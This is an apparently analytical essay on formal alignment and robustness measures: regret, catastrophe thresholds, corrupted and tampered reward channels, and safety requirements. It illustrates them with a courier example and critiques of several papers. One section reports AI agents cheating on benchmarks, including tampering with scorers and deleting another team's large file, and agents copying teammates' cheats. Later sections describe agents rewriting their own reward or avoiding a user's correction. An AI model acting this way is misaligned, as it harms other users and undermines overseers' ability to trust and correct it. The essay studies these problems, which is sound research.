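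In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues review how researchers have used these values and find problems with each. The worst achievable value is what a capable and malicious agent would bring about, but most people who worry about misaligned AI have in mind an agent that does damage while pursuing an unrelated goal. Marklund and colleagues compare this with people cutting down a rainforest, which is catastrophic for the animals but less so than if the people had set out to torture them.

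"Doing nothing" can mean that the agent takes no action or that there is no agent. A courier that waits at the depot with the parcel earns 0, while having no courier is worth 5, because the clerk takes over. Much of the research on side effects compares an agent with a version of itself that takes no action, but usually to decide what to penalise during training rather than to judge the agent's performance. Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a related baseline for agents that can ask a human to act for them, which is the value of always asking.

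Research on video games often uses random action as the zero point. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and coauthors scaled scores so that random play scored 0 and a human player scored 1. But the value of random action depends on the environment. Random key presses would barely affect a large city in a building game, while random steering would wreck a car. The value also depends on how many bad options there are. Adding two worthless choices would lower the courier's random value from 5.83 to 3.5, and every policy would appear to have improved.

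Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking using a reference policy, but designers can choose any reference. The comparison is more informative if the reference represents current practice, because a policy that does worse than a very good reference may still help people. A single reference also provides no scale, so their definition treats a policy that is barely worse than the reference the same as a disastrous one.

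### Units and normalised regret

The epsilon in epsilon-value alignment depends on the reward's scale, because rescaling the reward rescales every regret. If the designers switch from pounds to pence, the road's regret goes from 1.5 to 150, so the road no longer meets a tolerance of 2.

Normalised regret removes the unit by dividing by the range between the best and worst achievable values:

$$\frac{V_{\max}-V^{\pi}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}.$$

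At $q=0.95$, this is 0 for the bridge, $1.5/9.5$ or about 0.16 for the road, and 1 for scanning at the depot, in any currency. (If all policies have the same value, the ratio is undefined.)

The range depends on the worst thing the agent could do, however unlikely that is. Suppose the courier could also drive into a crowd, which is worth −100. The road's normalised regret then drops from 0.16 to 0.014, so a tolerance of 0.05 would now accept it, although the road is no better than before. A fixed tolerance therefore allows larger losses when the agent is able to do more damage.

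Normalised regret also doesn't show whether a robot is better or worse than no robot. Having no robot is worth 5, which puts the break-even point at 0.47, and the road's normalised regret is well below that. If the clerk were better at the job and earned 9, the break-even point would be 0.05, and a robot that took the road would make things worse.

Normalising is most questionable when the rewards themselves are uncertain. Take the set that contains the intended reward and the proxy that pays for scans, at $q=0.95$. The bridge has a regret of 0 under the intended reward and 0.5 under the proxy, while scanning at the depot has regrets of 9.5 and 0. The minimax-regret policy depends on how the designers scale the two:

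| Scaling | Bridge | Scan at depot | Regret under the intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 95% | 5% | 0.48 |
| Proxy multiplied by 100 | 16% | 84% | 7.98 |
| Both normalised | 80% | 20% | 1.9 |

Subtracting 20 from the proxy, which changed the maximin choice in the earlier example, has no effect here, but multiplying it by 100 does. Normalising prevents that, but it also makes the largest difference between the three choices' proxy values, which is 2, count as much as the difference of 9.5 under the intended reward. The designers have to decide how much a unit of one possible reward should count against a unit of another, because that is a judgement about what matters.

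Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a milder convention, in which the return lies between 0 and 1 in every level but needn't reach either end. This keeps levels comparable, so a level where the return can vary only slightly has little influence. However, a policy can then ignore such a level completely. For example, if the best return in a level is 0.01, a tolerance of 0.05 allows any behaviour there.

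### A definition of catastrophe

Even with a carefully chosen tolerance, regret can't distinguish a missed opportunity from damage. If having no robot is worth 5 whatever the state of the bridge, the break-even regret is 4.5 at $q=0.95$ and 3 at $q=0.6$. A courier with a regret of 4 therefore helps in the first case and does harm in the second.

Marklund and colleagues propose to measure harm between two new reference values. The baseline value, $V^{\emptyset}$, is the expected value if the designers deploy no agent and the world continues from its present state. A policy with a lower expected value is detrimental. This includes the policy of a robot that knocks over a vase, so the definition also needs a scale for how severe the harm is.

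The orthogonal value, $V^{\perp}$, provides the other end. It is the expected value, under the intended reward, of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what people want. Two conditions make this precise. The sequence must be statistically independent of the intended reward, and its distribution must be the simplest one, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance $V$ is then $\eta$-catastrophic, for a number $\eta$ from 0 to 1, if

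$$V\le\eta\,V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)\,V^{\emptyset}.$$

At $\eta=0$ this means doing no better than having no agent, and at $\eta=1$ no better than the unrelated sequence. In between, $\eta$ is how far the agent's value has fallen from $V^{\emptyset}$ toward $V^{\perp}$, as a fraction of the gap between them. The definition makes sense only if $V^{\emptyset}$ is larger than $V^{\perp}$.

Marklund and colleagues expect it to be larger in realistic cases, because the present state of the world already suits people. Past generations improved the world, and people are still improving it. People also evolved to want what was there, such as oxygen. An unrelated sequence of states would have none of these advantages.

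For the courier, let the baseline value be 5 and the orthogonal value 0, the value of a parcel that stays where it is. The threshold is then $5(1-\eta)$. At $q=0.95$, the bridge and the road both have values above the baseline, so neither is catastrophic to any degree. A courier that always scans at the depot is 1-catastrophic. One that takes the bridge half the time and otherwise scans at the depot earns 4.75, so it is 0.05-catastrophic, even though its regret is half the maximum.

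An undelivered parcel isn't a catastrophe, but the courier gets the highest score because the parcel is the only thing in the model. Since $\eta$ is a proportion, a high value indicates a catastrophe in the ordinary sense only if the model includes most of what people value. The scale also stops at 1, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that loses the parcel from one that drives into a crowd.

### The gridworld and the Minecraft city

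Marklund and colleagues calculate both values in a 48-by-48 grid whose edges wrap around. Reward is highest near one square and lowest near another, and both squares are equally likely to be anywhere in the grid. A sequence of states chosen without any information about where these two squares are is as likely to be near one as the other, so its expected reward is zero at every step and the orthogonal value is exactly 0.

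The present state is likely to be fairly close to the good square, because people have been improving it. With no agent, the state moves one step closer with probability 0.8 each time. At a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8. People would get 4.1 of this if the expected reward stayed at its present level, and the other 3.7 comes from further improvement. An agent whose expected return was 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic.

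The gap is positive because the example assumes that the present state is good and improving. Marklund and colleagues chose the distributions for concreteness, and they note that a contrived example with the opposite assumption would have a negative baseline value. They also concede that moving around a grid does not look like a catastrophe. The calculation illustrates the definition but gives no evidence about how large the gap is in the real world.

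For that they turn to Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. A designer wants a particular city, and a human player has worked on it for a long time before the designer considers adding an AI agent. If the world has a billion cells and 440 types of block, it has $440^{10^9}$ possible states. The argument, which is informal, then goes as follows:

1. In the programming language Python, the essential part of a program that makes every state equally likely takes only 12 symbols.
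2. A state drawn this way is a jumble of blocks that almost certainly contains no buildings or parks, so the city is gone.
3. The simplest distribution has a program at least as short as this one.
4. A program that made good cities likely would have to describe some of their features, which would almost certainly take more than 12 symbols.
5. The simplest distribution therefore almost certainly loses the city too.

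The orthogonal value is much better than the worst achievable value for the same reason. If the designer has a phobia of spiders, every building in the worst possible city looks like a giant spider, and 12 symbols are too few to describe that either.

### Whose prior, and which programming language?

Both reference values are averages over a prior, a probability distribution that represents the designer's uncertainty. Some of that uncertainty is ignorance about the world. The rest exists because the designer hasn't yet written down what they want, though in principle they could with enough time. Marklund and colleagues reject the common choice of using the agent's own beliefs as the prior, because those beliefs are part of the design being evaluated.

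The agent's performance is an average over the same prior, so the definition evaluates a design method before anyone knows how a particular agent turns out. Suppose a method has a 0.9 probability of producing a courier that takes the bridge and a 0.1 probability of producing one that always scans at the depot. The method's expected value at $q=0.95$ is 8.55, well above the baseline of 5, so it isn't catastrophic to any degree. A designer who puts the probability of the bad courier at 0.6 expects only 3.8 and considers the same method 0.24-catastrophic. The definition can miss a rare disaster that a worst-case criterion would catch, and two people with different priors can disagree about whether a method is safe.

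The programming language matters because it determines which distribution is simplest. If someone invented a language in which a single symbol stood for the designer's ideal city, the orthogonal value would be the best value possible. Marklund and colleagues consider such languages pathological and expect their argument to hold in all common ones. They prove that, in any language, simple distributions can't put much probability on sets of states that few programs produce. But the bound contains a constant that depends on the language, so it doesn't rule out this counterexample. They don't explain why simple states in ordinary languages should so rarely be desirable.

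The difficulty arises even in ordinary languages when the model is small. "The parcel is at the depot" and "the parcel is with the customer" take about equally short programs to describe, but one is worth 0 and the other 10. Requiring independence from the intended reward doesn't help if the designer already knows that reward, because any sequence is independent of something that can't vary. The courier's orthogonal value of 0 is therefore a stipulation. The Minecraft argument works because good cities are complicated, and the definition is well justified only where the things people value are complicated.

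### What a cheating rate measures

Published tests of current AI agents rarely report regret or value relative to a baseline. For example, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test that measures the share of runs in which agents built on language models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Some of the results were:

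| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

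These rates measure how often an agent cheats, not its regret. Deleting another team's file counts the same as a harmless shortcut, and an agent that fails every task without cheating gets a perfect score. Converting a rate into a regret requires assigning a loss to each cheat. For example, a courier that scans at the depot on 0.8% of its trips and otherwise takes the bridge has a regret of only 0.08 at $q=0.95$. If each false scan also caused a loss of 1,000, its regret would be about 8.1.

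An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show the worst case. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% average could come from cheating in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. A model that averages 4.1% could cheat in every run of one scenario and almost never in the others. The average covers only the situations Gray Swan chose to include.

The rate can depend heavily on which situations are chosen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. On a new problem with no record of teammates' work, 70% of the agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat did so again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. These results don't show how any particular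 model in the table would behave in a team, but they make it unsafe to treat a low average as a limit on what an agent will do in other situations.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute measures cheating on a different set of tasks, using an automated monitor that reads each agent's reasoning and actions. Because the monitor may miss some cases, the institute treats its rates as lower bounds. Agents may therefore cheat more often than these rates indicate, even on the tasks tested.

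## Does robustness imply alignment, or alignment robustness?

If robustness guaranteed alignment, or alignment guaranteed robustness, testers would need to check only one of them. The courier shows that neither guarantee holds.

Scanning at the depot earns a proxy reward of 10 for every $q$ between 0.6 and 0.95. Under that reward, it has the best worst-case value of any policy and zero regret throughout the range, so it is as robust as a policy can be. But it never delivers a parcel, and its regret under the intended reward is at least 8. Taking the bridge is exactly aligned at $q=0.95$ but less robust than taking the road, because over the whole range the bridge guarantees only 6 and the road guarantees 8.

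Robustness doesn't imply alignment even when both are judged by the intended reward. The road is then the maximin policy, but at $q=0.95$ it has a regret of 1.5. Robustness implies alignment only if it also requires low regret. If a policy's regret under the intended reward is at most $\epsilon$ for every $q$ in the set, and the actual $q$ is in the set, the policy is aligned to within $\epsilon$ by definition. Alignment at a single $q$ still doesn't imply alignment at the others.

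### When the reward signal may be wrong

Arguments for a deeper connection usually start from the reward signal, which can break like any other part of a machine. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model this with a corrupt reward Markov decision process. It adds a corruption function $C_s$, which turns the true reward $\dot R(s)$ in state $s$ into the reward that the agent observes:

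$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is. According to *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), the model also covers side effects and agents that avoid supervision.

The agent doesn't know the dynamics, the true reward or the corruption function, only a set of possibilities for each. Its score is its largest regret in true reward over all combinations, which makes this a test of robustness and alignment together. If the sets allow every true reward and every corruption function, the test is hopeless. Writing $\mathcal M$ for all the combinations, Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy $\pi$ satisfies

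$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\max_{\pi'}\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi'),$$

so even the best policy's largest regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which the true reward is $1-\dot R$ and the corruption function is reversed so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and it misses in one whatever true reward it collects in the other. Its two regrets add up to the difference between the best and worst achievable totals, so at least one of them must be at least half that difference.

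At $q=0.95$, the courier's intended values, divided by ten, are 0.95 for the bridge, 0.8 for the road and 0 for the depot scan. In the mirror-image world they are 0.05, 0.2 and 1. If the courier can't tell the two worlds apart, its best option is to toss a coin between the bridge and the depot scan, which gives a regret of 0.475 in each world.

Suppose the agent can reach any state and stay there, high true rewards are common, and at most two of ten risky states are corrupt. Even under these seemingly generous assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose 0.9 per step in the long run. So can an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximises expected true reward. After exploring, this second agent settles on the state its beliefs favour, but it could have made the same observations in a world where that state is the worst.

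An agent can limit its loss by picking a risky state at random and staying there. Under the same assumptions, such a state is worth at least 0.5 on average, so the agent loses at most 0.5 per step in expectation. Everitt and colleagues find that quantilizers, which choose randomly among high-scoring options, may be more robust when high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

Better information can solve the problem completely. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it has no other reading to check a corrupt one against. If at most $k$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2k$ states, which ensures that most of the readings are correct. With one corrupt location, for example, the courier would need reports on the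 depot scan from three locations.

This works only if the error depends on where the agent is when it gets the report. A supervisor who wrongly approves of depot scans will give the same wrong answer everywhere.

### Tampering as a mirror image of robustness

In the corruption model, the designers don't know how the reward signal fails. An agent could also cause the failure by tampering with the hardware that computes its reward. *The Hammer and the Nuke*, a 2026 essay on a personal website, argues that this problem is the mirror image of a known robustness problem, and that robustness is therefore necessary for alignment.

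The essay splits the state into the part relevant to the task, $x$, and the physical state of the reward hardware, $y$. Let $\tilde R$ be the reward the agent observes and $R$ the reward that the hardware should compute. The difference is the tampering residual,

$$\nu(x,y,a)=\tilde R(x,y,a)-R(x,a),$$

which is zero while the hardware works properly. In the robustness problem, an outside adversary picks $\nu$ from a fixed set $\mathcal N$ to hurt the agent. The essay describes the tampering agent by replacing the minimum with a maximum, over a set $\mathcal N_\pi$ that depends on what the policy can reach:

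$$\max_\pi\min_{\nu\in\mathcal N}\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t(R_t+\nu_t)\Big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_\pi\max_{\nu\in\mathcal N_\pi}\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t(R_t+\nu_t)\Big].$$

The inner maximum has no effect because the essay defines $\nu$ as a fixed function of state and action, so the policy and the dynamics fully determine the residual. The set $\mathcal N_\pi$ therefore has one member, and a minimum over it would give the same answer. The problem reduces to an ordinary decision process with reward $\tilde R$. In this form, the tampering problem is easier than the adversarial one because it has no second player, although the essay calls it harder.

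The essay then asks which kinds of robustness prevent tampering. It correctly says that a high worst-case value doesn't, since a policy can guard against bad changes to its reward and still seek out good ones. It recommends invariance instead. A policy is tampering-invariant if

$$\pi(\cdot\mid x,y)=\pi(\cdot\mid x,y')$$

whenever the two physical states differ only in the reward channel. According to the essay, tampering can't change what such an agent does, so the agent has no incentive to tamper.

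A policy that always tampers is also invariant. Suppose the courier can write the number 1,000 into the memory that stores its reward. A courier that does this on every trip, whatever the memory contains, satisfies the definition and earns far more observed reward than it could by delivering parcels. The definition allows this because invariance restricts only what a policy responds to. Constant policies pass tests of invariance to observation noise for the same reason.

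Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the incentive to tamper with the reward function using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what and what the agent knows when it acts. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. For tampering, the chain runs from the action to the reward function to the reward. Invariance leaves this chain intact because it removes a different arrow, the one from the reward function to the agent's later actions.

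Their proposals change what the agent optimises. In a small grid, the agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function initially favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, and stepping on either of two tiles changes it directly. The optimal behaviour depends on the agent's design:

| What the agent optimises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Observed reward | Changes the function to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
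| Its current reward function, allowing for the effect of later changes on its own actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Its current reward function, planning as if it would never change | Doesn't avoid the user or use the tiles, and collects diamonds |
| The intended reward, with the user's correction as evidence | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the design in the third row removes the incentive to influence the reward function if the function does not affect the world directly and the reward depends only on the state of the world. The first condition could fail if, for example, other agents can read the function and cooperate only with an agent whose function they like.

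The essay's argument does apply to the design in the second row. That agent protects its reward function only because a change would alter its later actions. If its later actions did not depend on the function, it would have no reason to avoid the user, but the user could no longer correct it.

The essay concludes that methods for certifying invariance, such as randomized smoothing, are progress towards alignment, while adversarial training is not. This distinction has no basis without the link from invariance to incentives. The essay concedes that invariance does not address the difference between the proxy and the intended reward, and that nobody knows how to specify which parts of the world make up the reward channel.

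### Safety for every input

Other researchers have tried to put robustness and alignment into one definition. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, calls a policy $\epsilon$-robustly safe if

$$\pi(x')\notin D\quad\text{for every input }x\text{ and every }x'\text{ within distance }\epsilon\text{ of }x,$$

where $D$ is the set of catastrophic outcomes. Since $x$ already ranges over all inputs, the neighbouring inputs add nothing, and the definition just says that the policy never causes a catastrophe. The distance $\epsilon$ would matter only if $x$ were restricted, for example to the inputs used in testing. The definition also doesn't require the policy to be useful. A courier that never leaves the depot would probably satisfy it.

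The strongest of the five impossibility results Yao claims is about verification. For any logical formula with $m$ variables, one can build a policy that acts safely on an input if the formula is true for it and unsafely otherwise. The policy is safe on all $2^m$ inputs exactly when the formula is always true, and nobody knows a fast way to check that for every formula. The problem is just as hard if the tester tolerates failures on a share of inputs smaller than $2^{-m}$.

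This shows that no fast method is likely to verify every policy, but designers may still be able to build a particular policy that is easy to verify. Larger tolerances are also easier to test. A policy that fails on at least 1% of inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 random tests. For the tolerance of one in a billion that Yao considers necessary for high-impact systems, reaching the same confidence takes about 3 billion tests.

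Yao also claims that robustly safe neural networks have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of possible weights. To prove this, Yao argues that a tiny change to any safe network's weights can push its safety margin below $\epsilon$. That can happen if the margin is exactly $\epsilon$, but a network with a larger margin stays safe under small enough changes because, as Yao states in the proof, the margin changes continuously with the weights.

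A simple counterexample is a network that outputs $wx+b$ for inputs between 0 and 1, where only outputs above 1 are catastrophic. Every network with $w$ and $b$ between 0 and 0.4 is safe, and these networks fill a square in the space of weights. Two of Yao's other results, about learning from finite data and about training paths, assume that the safe set is thin, so they need a separate justification. In Yao's own simulation, only 0.372% of 50,000 random linear policies had a hazard probability below 0.01, but training doesn't choose policies at random.

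### Representing everyone, robustly

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, a position paper about language models trained on human feedback, propose a trilemma. They argue that no training procedure can represent diverse human values, be robust and remain computationally feasible. If $V_h(\pi)$ is the value that person $h$ assigns to a policy and $\hat V(\pi)$ is the reward model's estimate, the first two conditions are

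$$\big|\mathbb E_h[V_h(\pi)]-\hat V(\pi)\big|\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Pr_a\big(\mathbb E_h[V_h(\pi;a)]\ge V_{\min}\big)\ge1-\delta.$$

The condition on the left, called representativeness, measures the accuracy of the reward model, not the quality of the policy. If everyone assigns a value of 0 to a courier that scans at the depot, and the reward model does too, that courier is perfectly representative. The condition also averages over people. If nine people in ten value a policy at 10 and the tenth values it at −10, an estimate of 8 is correct, although the policy is terrible for one person in ten.

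The condition on the right requires the average value to reach $V_{\min}$ with high probability when the disturbance $a$ is drawn at random. It allows total failure under a fraction $\delta$ of disturbances, although Sahoo and colleagues describe it as covering worst-case ones.

Sahoo and colleagues say that they prove the trilemma, with the required resources growing exponentially in the number of dimensions of context, but they state it only informally and support it with sketches of what goes wrong when a procedure secures two of the properties. The size of the population can't be the obstacle by itself. If people rate a policy from 0 to 1, a random sample of about 18,500 people is enough to estimate the average rating to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the population is. Exponential growth would have to come from the search for a good policy, and showing that would take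 a proof. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case reasoning may overstate the resources needed, and that they have no data on where current systems fall.

### Many requirements instead of one objective

A more careful proposal comes from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*. They replace the single objective with a large collection of requirements, each consisting of a loss function $\ell$, a distribution $\mathcal D$ of situations and a threshold $\tau$ for acceptable loss. They call these requirements proxies. Given a probability distribution $\mathcal T$ over requirements, the aim is to find a model $h$ that minimises

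$$\Pr_{(\ell,\mathcal D,\tau)\sim\mathcal T}\Big(\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}[\ell(h,x)]>\tau\Big),$$

the probability of violating a randomly drawn requirement. Because requirements can differ in both what they measure and where they measure it, the formula covers wrong objectives and changed conditions together. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to imitate human drivers on ordinary roads and another to avoid collisions in rare hazards. Once the car meets the imitation requirement, imitating people even better can't make up for collisions.

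Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much testing a finished model needs. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and testers want to detect any model whose loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5% of requirements. They can draw 120 fresh requirements and test the model on 35 examples of each, 4,200 in total. A model that bad has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. The guarantee holds however the model was trained, as long as the test requirements are independent of the model.

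Their result about training assumes more, namely that some model satisfies essentially all requirements with room to spare, and that the training method comes close to the best possible result for every weighting of them. Repeatedly giving more weight to violated requirements then produces a collection of models that satisfies all the training requirements on average, when one model is picked at random for each task. The theorem doesn't cover requirements left out of training, and the main question they leave open is how many training requirements it takes to generalise to new ones.

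All the guarantees also depend on $\mathcal T$ representing what people want. Suppose the courier has 200 equally likely requirements, about speed, battery use, scanning and so on, and only one of them is that parcels arrive. A courier that scans at the depot might violate just that one, which is 0.5% of requirements and well within the 5% limit. It would pass the 120 tests more than half the time, because they would probably not include the arrival requirement. Designers can give important requirements more weight, but only if they know which ones are important.

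### One condition for both

A condition that requires both properties directly is

$$\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}_{R,P}-V^{\pi}_{R,P}\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every }R\in\mathcal R\text{ and every }P\in\mathcal P.$$

This limits regret under every possible intended reward and every possible dynamics, much like the worst-case regret in Everitt and colleagues' 2017 model. If each set has one member, the condition is alignment to within $\epsilon$ from the usual starting point. If only the dynamics vary, it is robustness measured by regret. A policy that meets the condition is therefore aligned and robust if the sets contain the intended reward and the actual dynamics.

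The condition leaves the sets, the units and the tolerance to the designers, and each can change the result. Let $q$ range from 0.6 to 0.95. The policies with the smallest possible largest regret are then:

| Rewards in the set | Bridge | Road | Scan at depot | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward only | 43% | 57% | 0% | 0.86 |
| Intended reward and proxy | 0% | 95% | 5% | 1.9 |
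| Intended reward and proxy × 10 | 0% | 34% | 66% | 6.79 |

With a tolerance of 1, some policy passes if the designers are sure of the intended reward, but none does if they also allow for the proxy. A larger set of rewards guards against more mistakes but can make the guarantee unattainable. In the extreme case where the set contains both $R$ and $-R$, no policy can meet a tolerance below half the difference between the best and worst achievable values, by the same mirror-image argument as in the corruption model.

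As with $q=0.95$ alone, the policy depends on the proxy's units. Everitt and Hutter fix the units by rescaling both utilities to mean 0 and mean square 1. Designers can also set a separate tolerance for each reward, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do with their thresholds, but must still weigh one reward against another.

A stricter tolerance isn't always better either. With both rewards in their original units and a tolerance of 2, a courier can pass by always taking the road, and its regret under the intended reward is then at most 1.5. Tightening the tolerance to 1.9 rules out this policy. The only policy that still passes is to scan at the depot 5% of the time, and its regret under the intended reward can reach 1.9.
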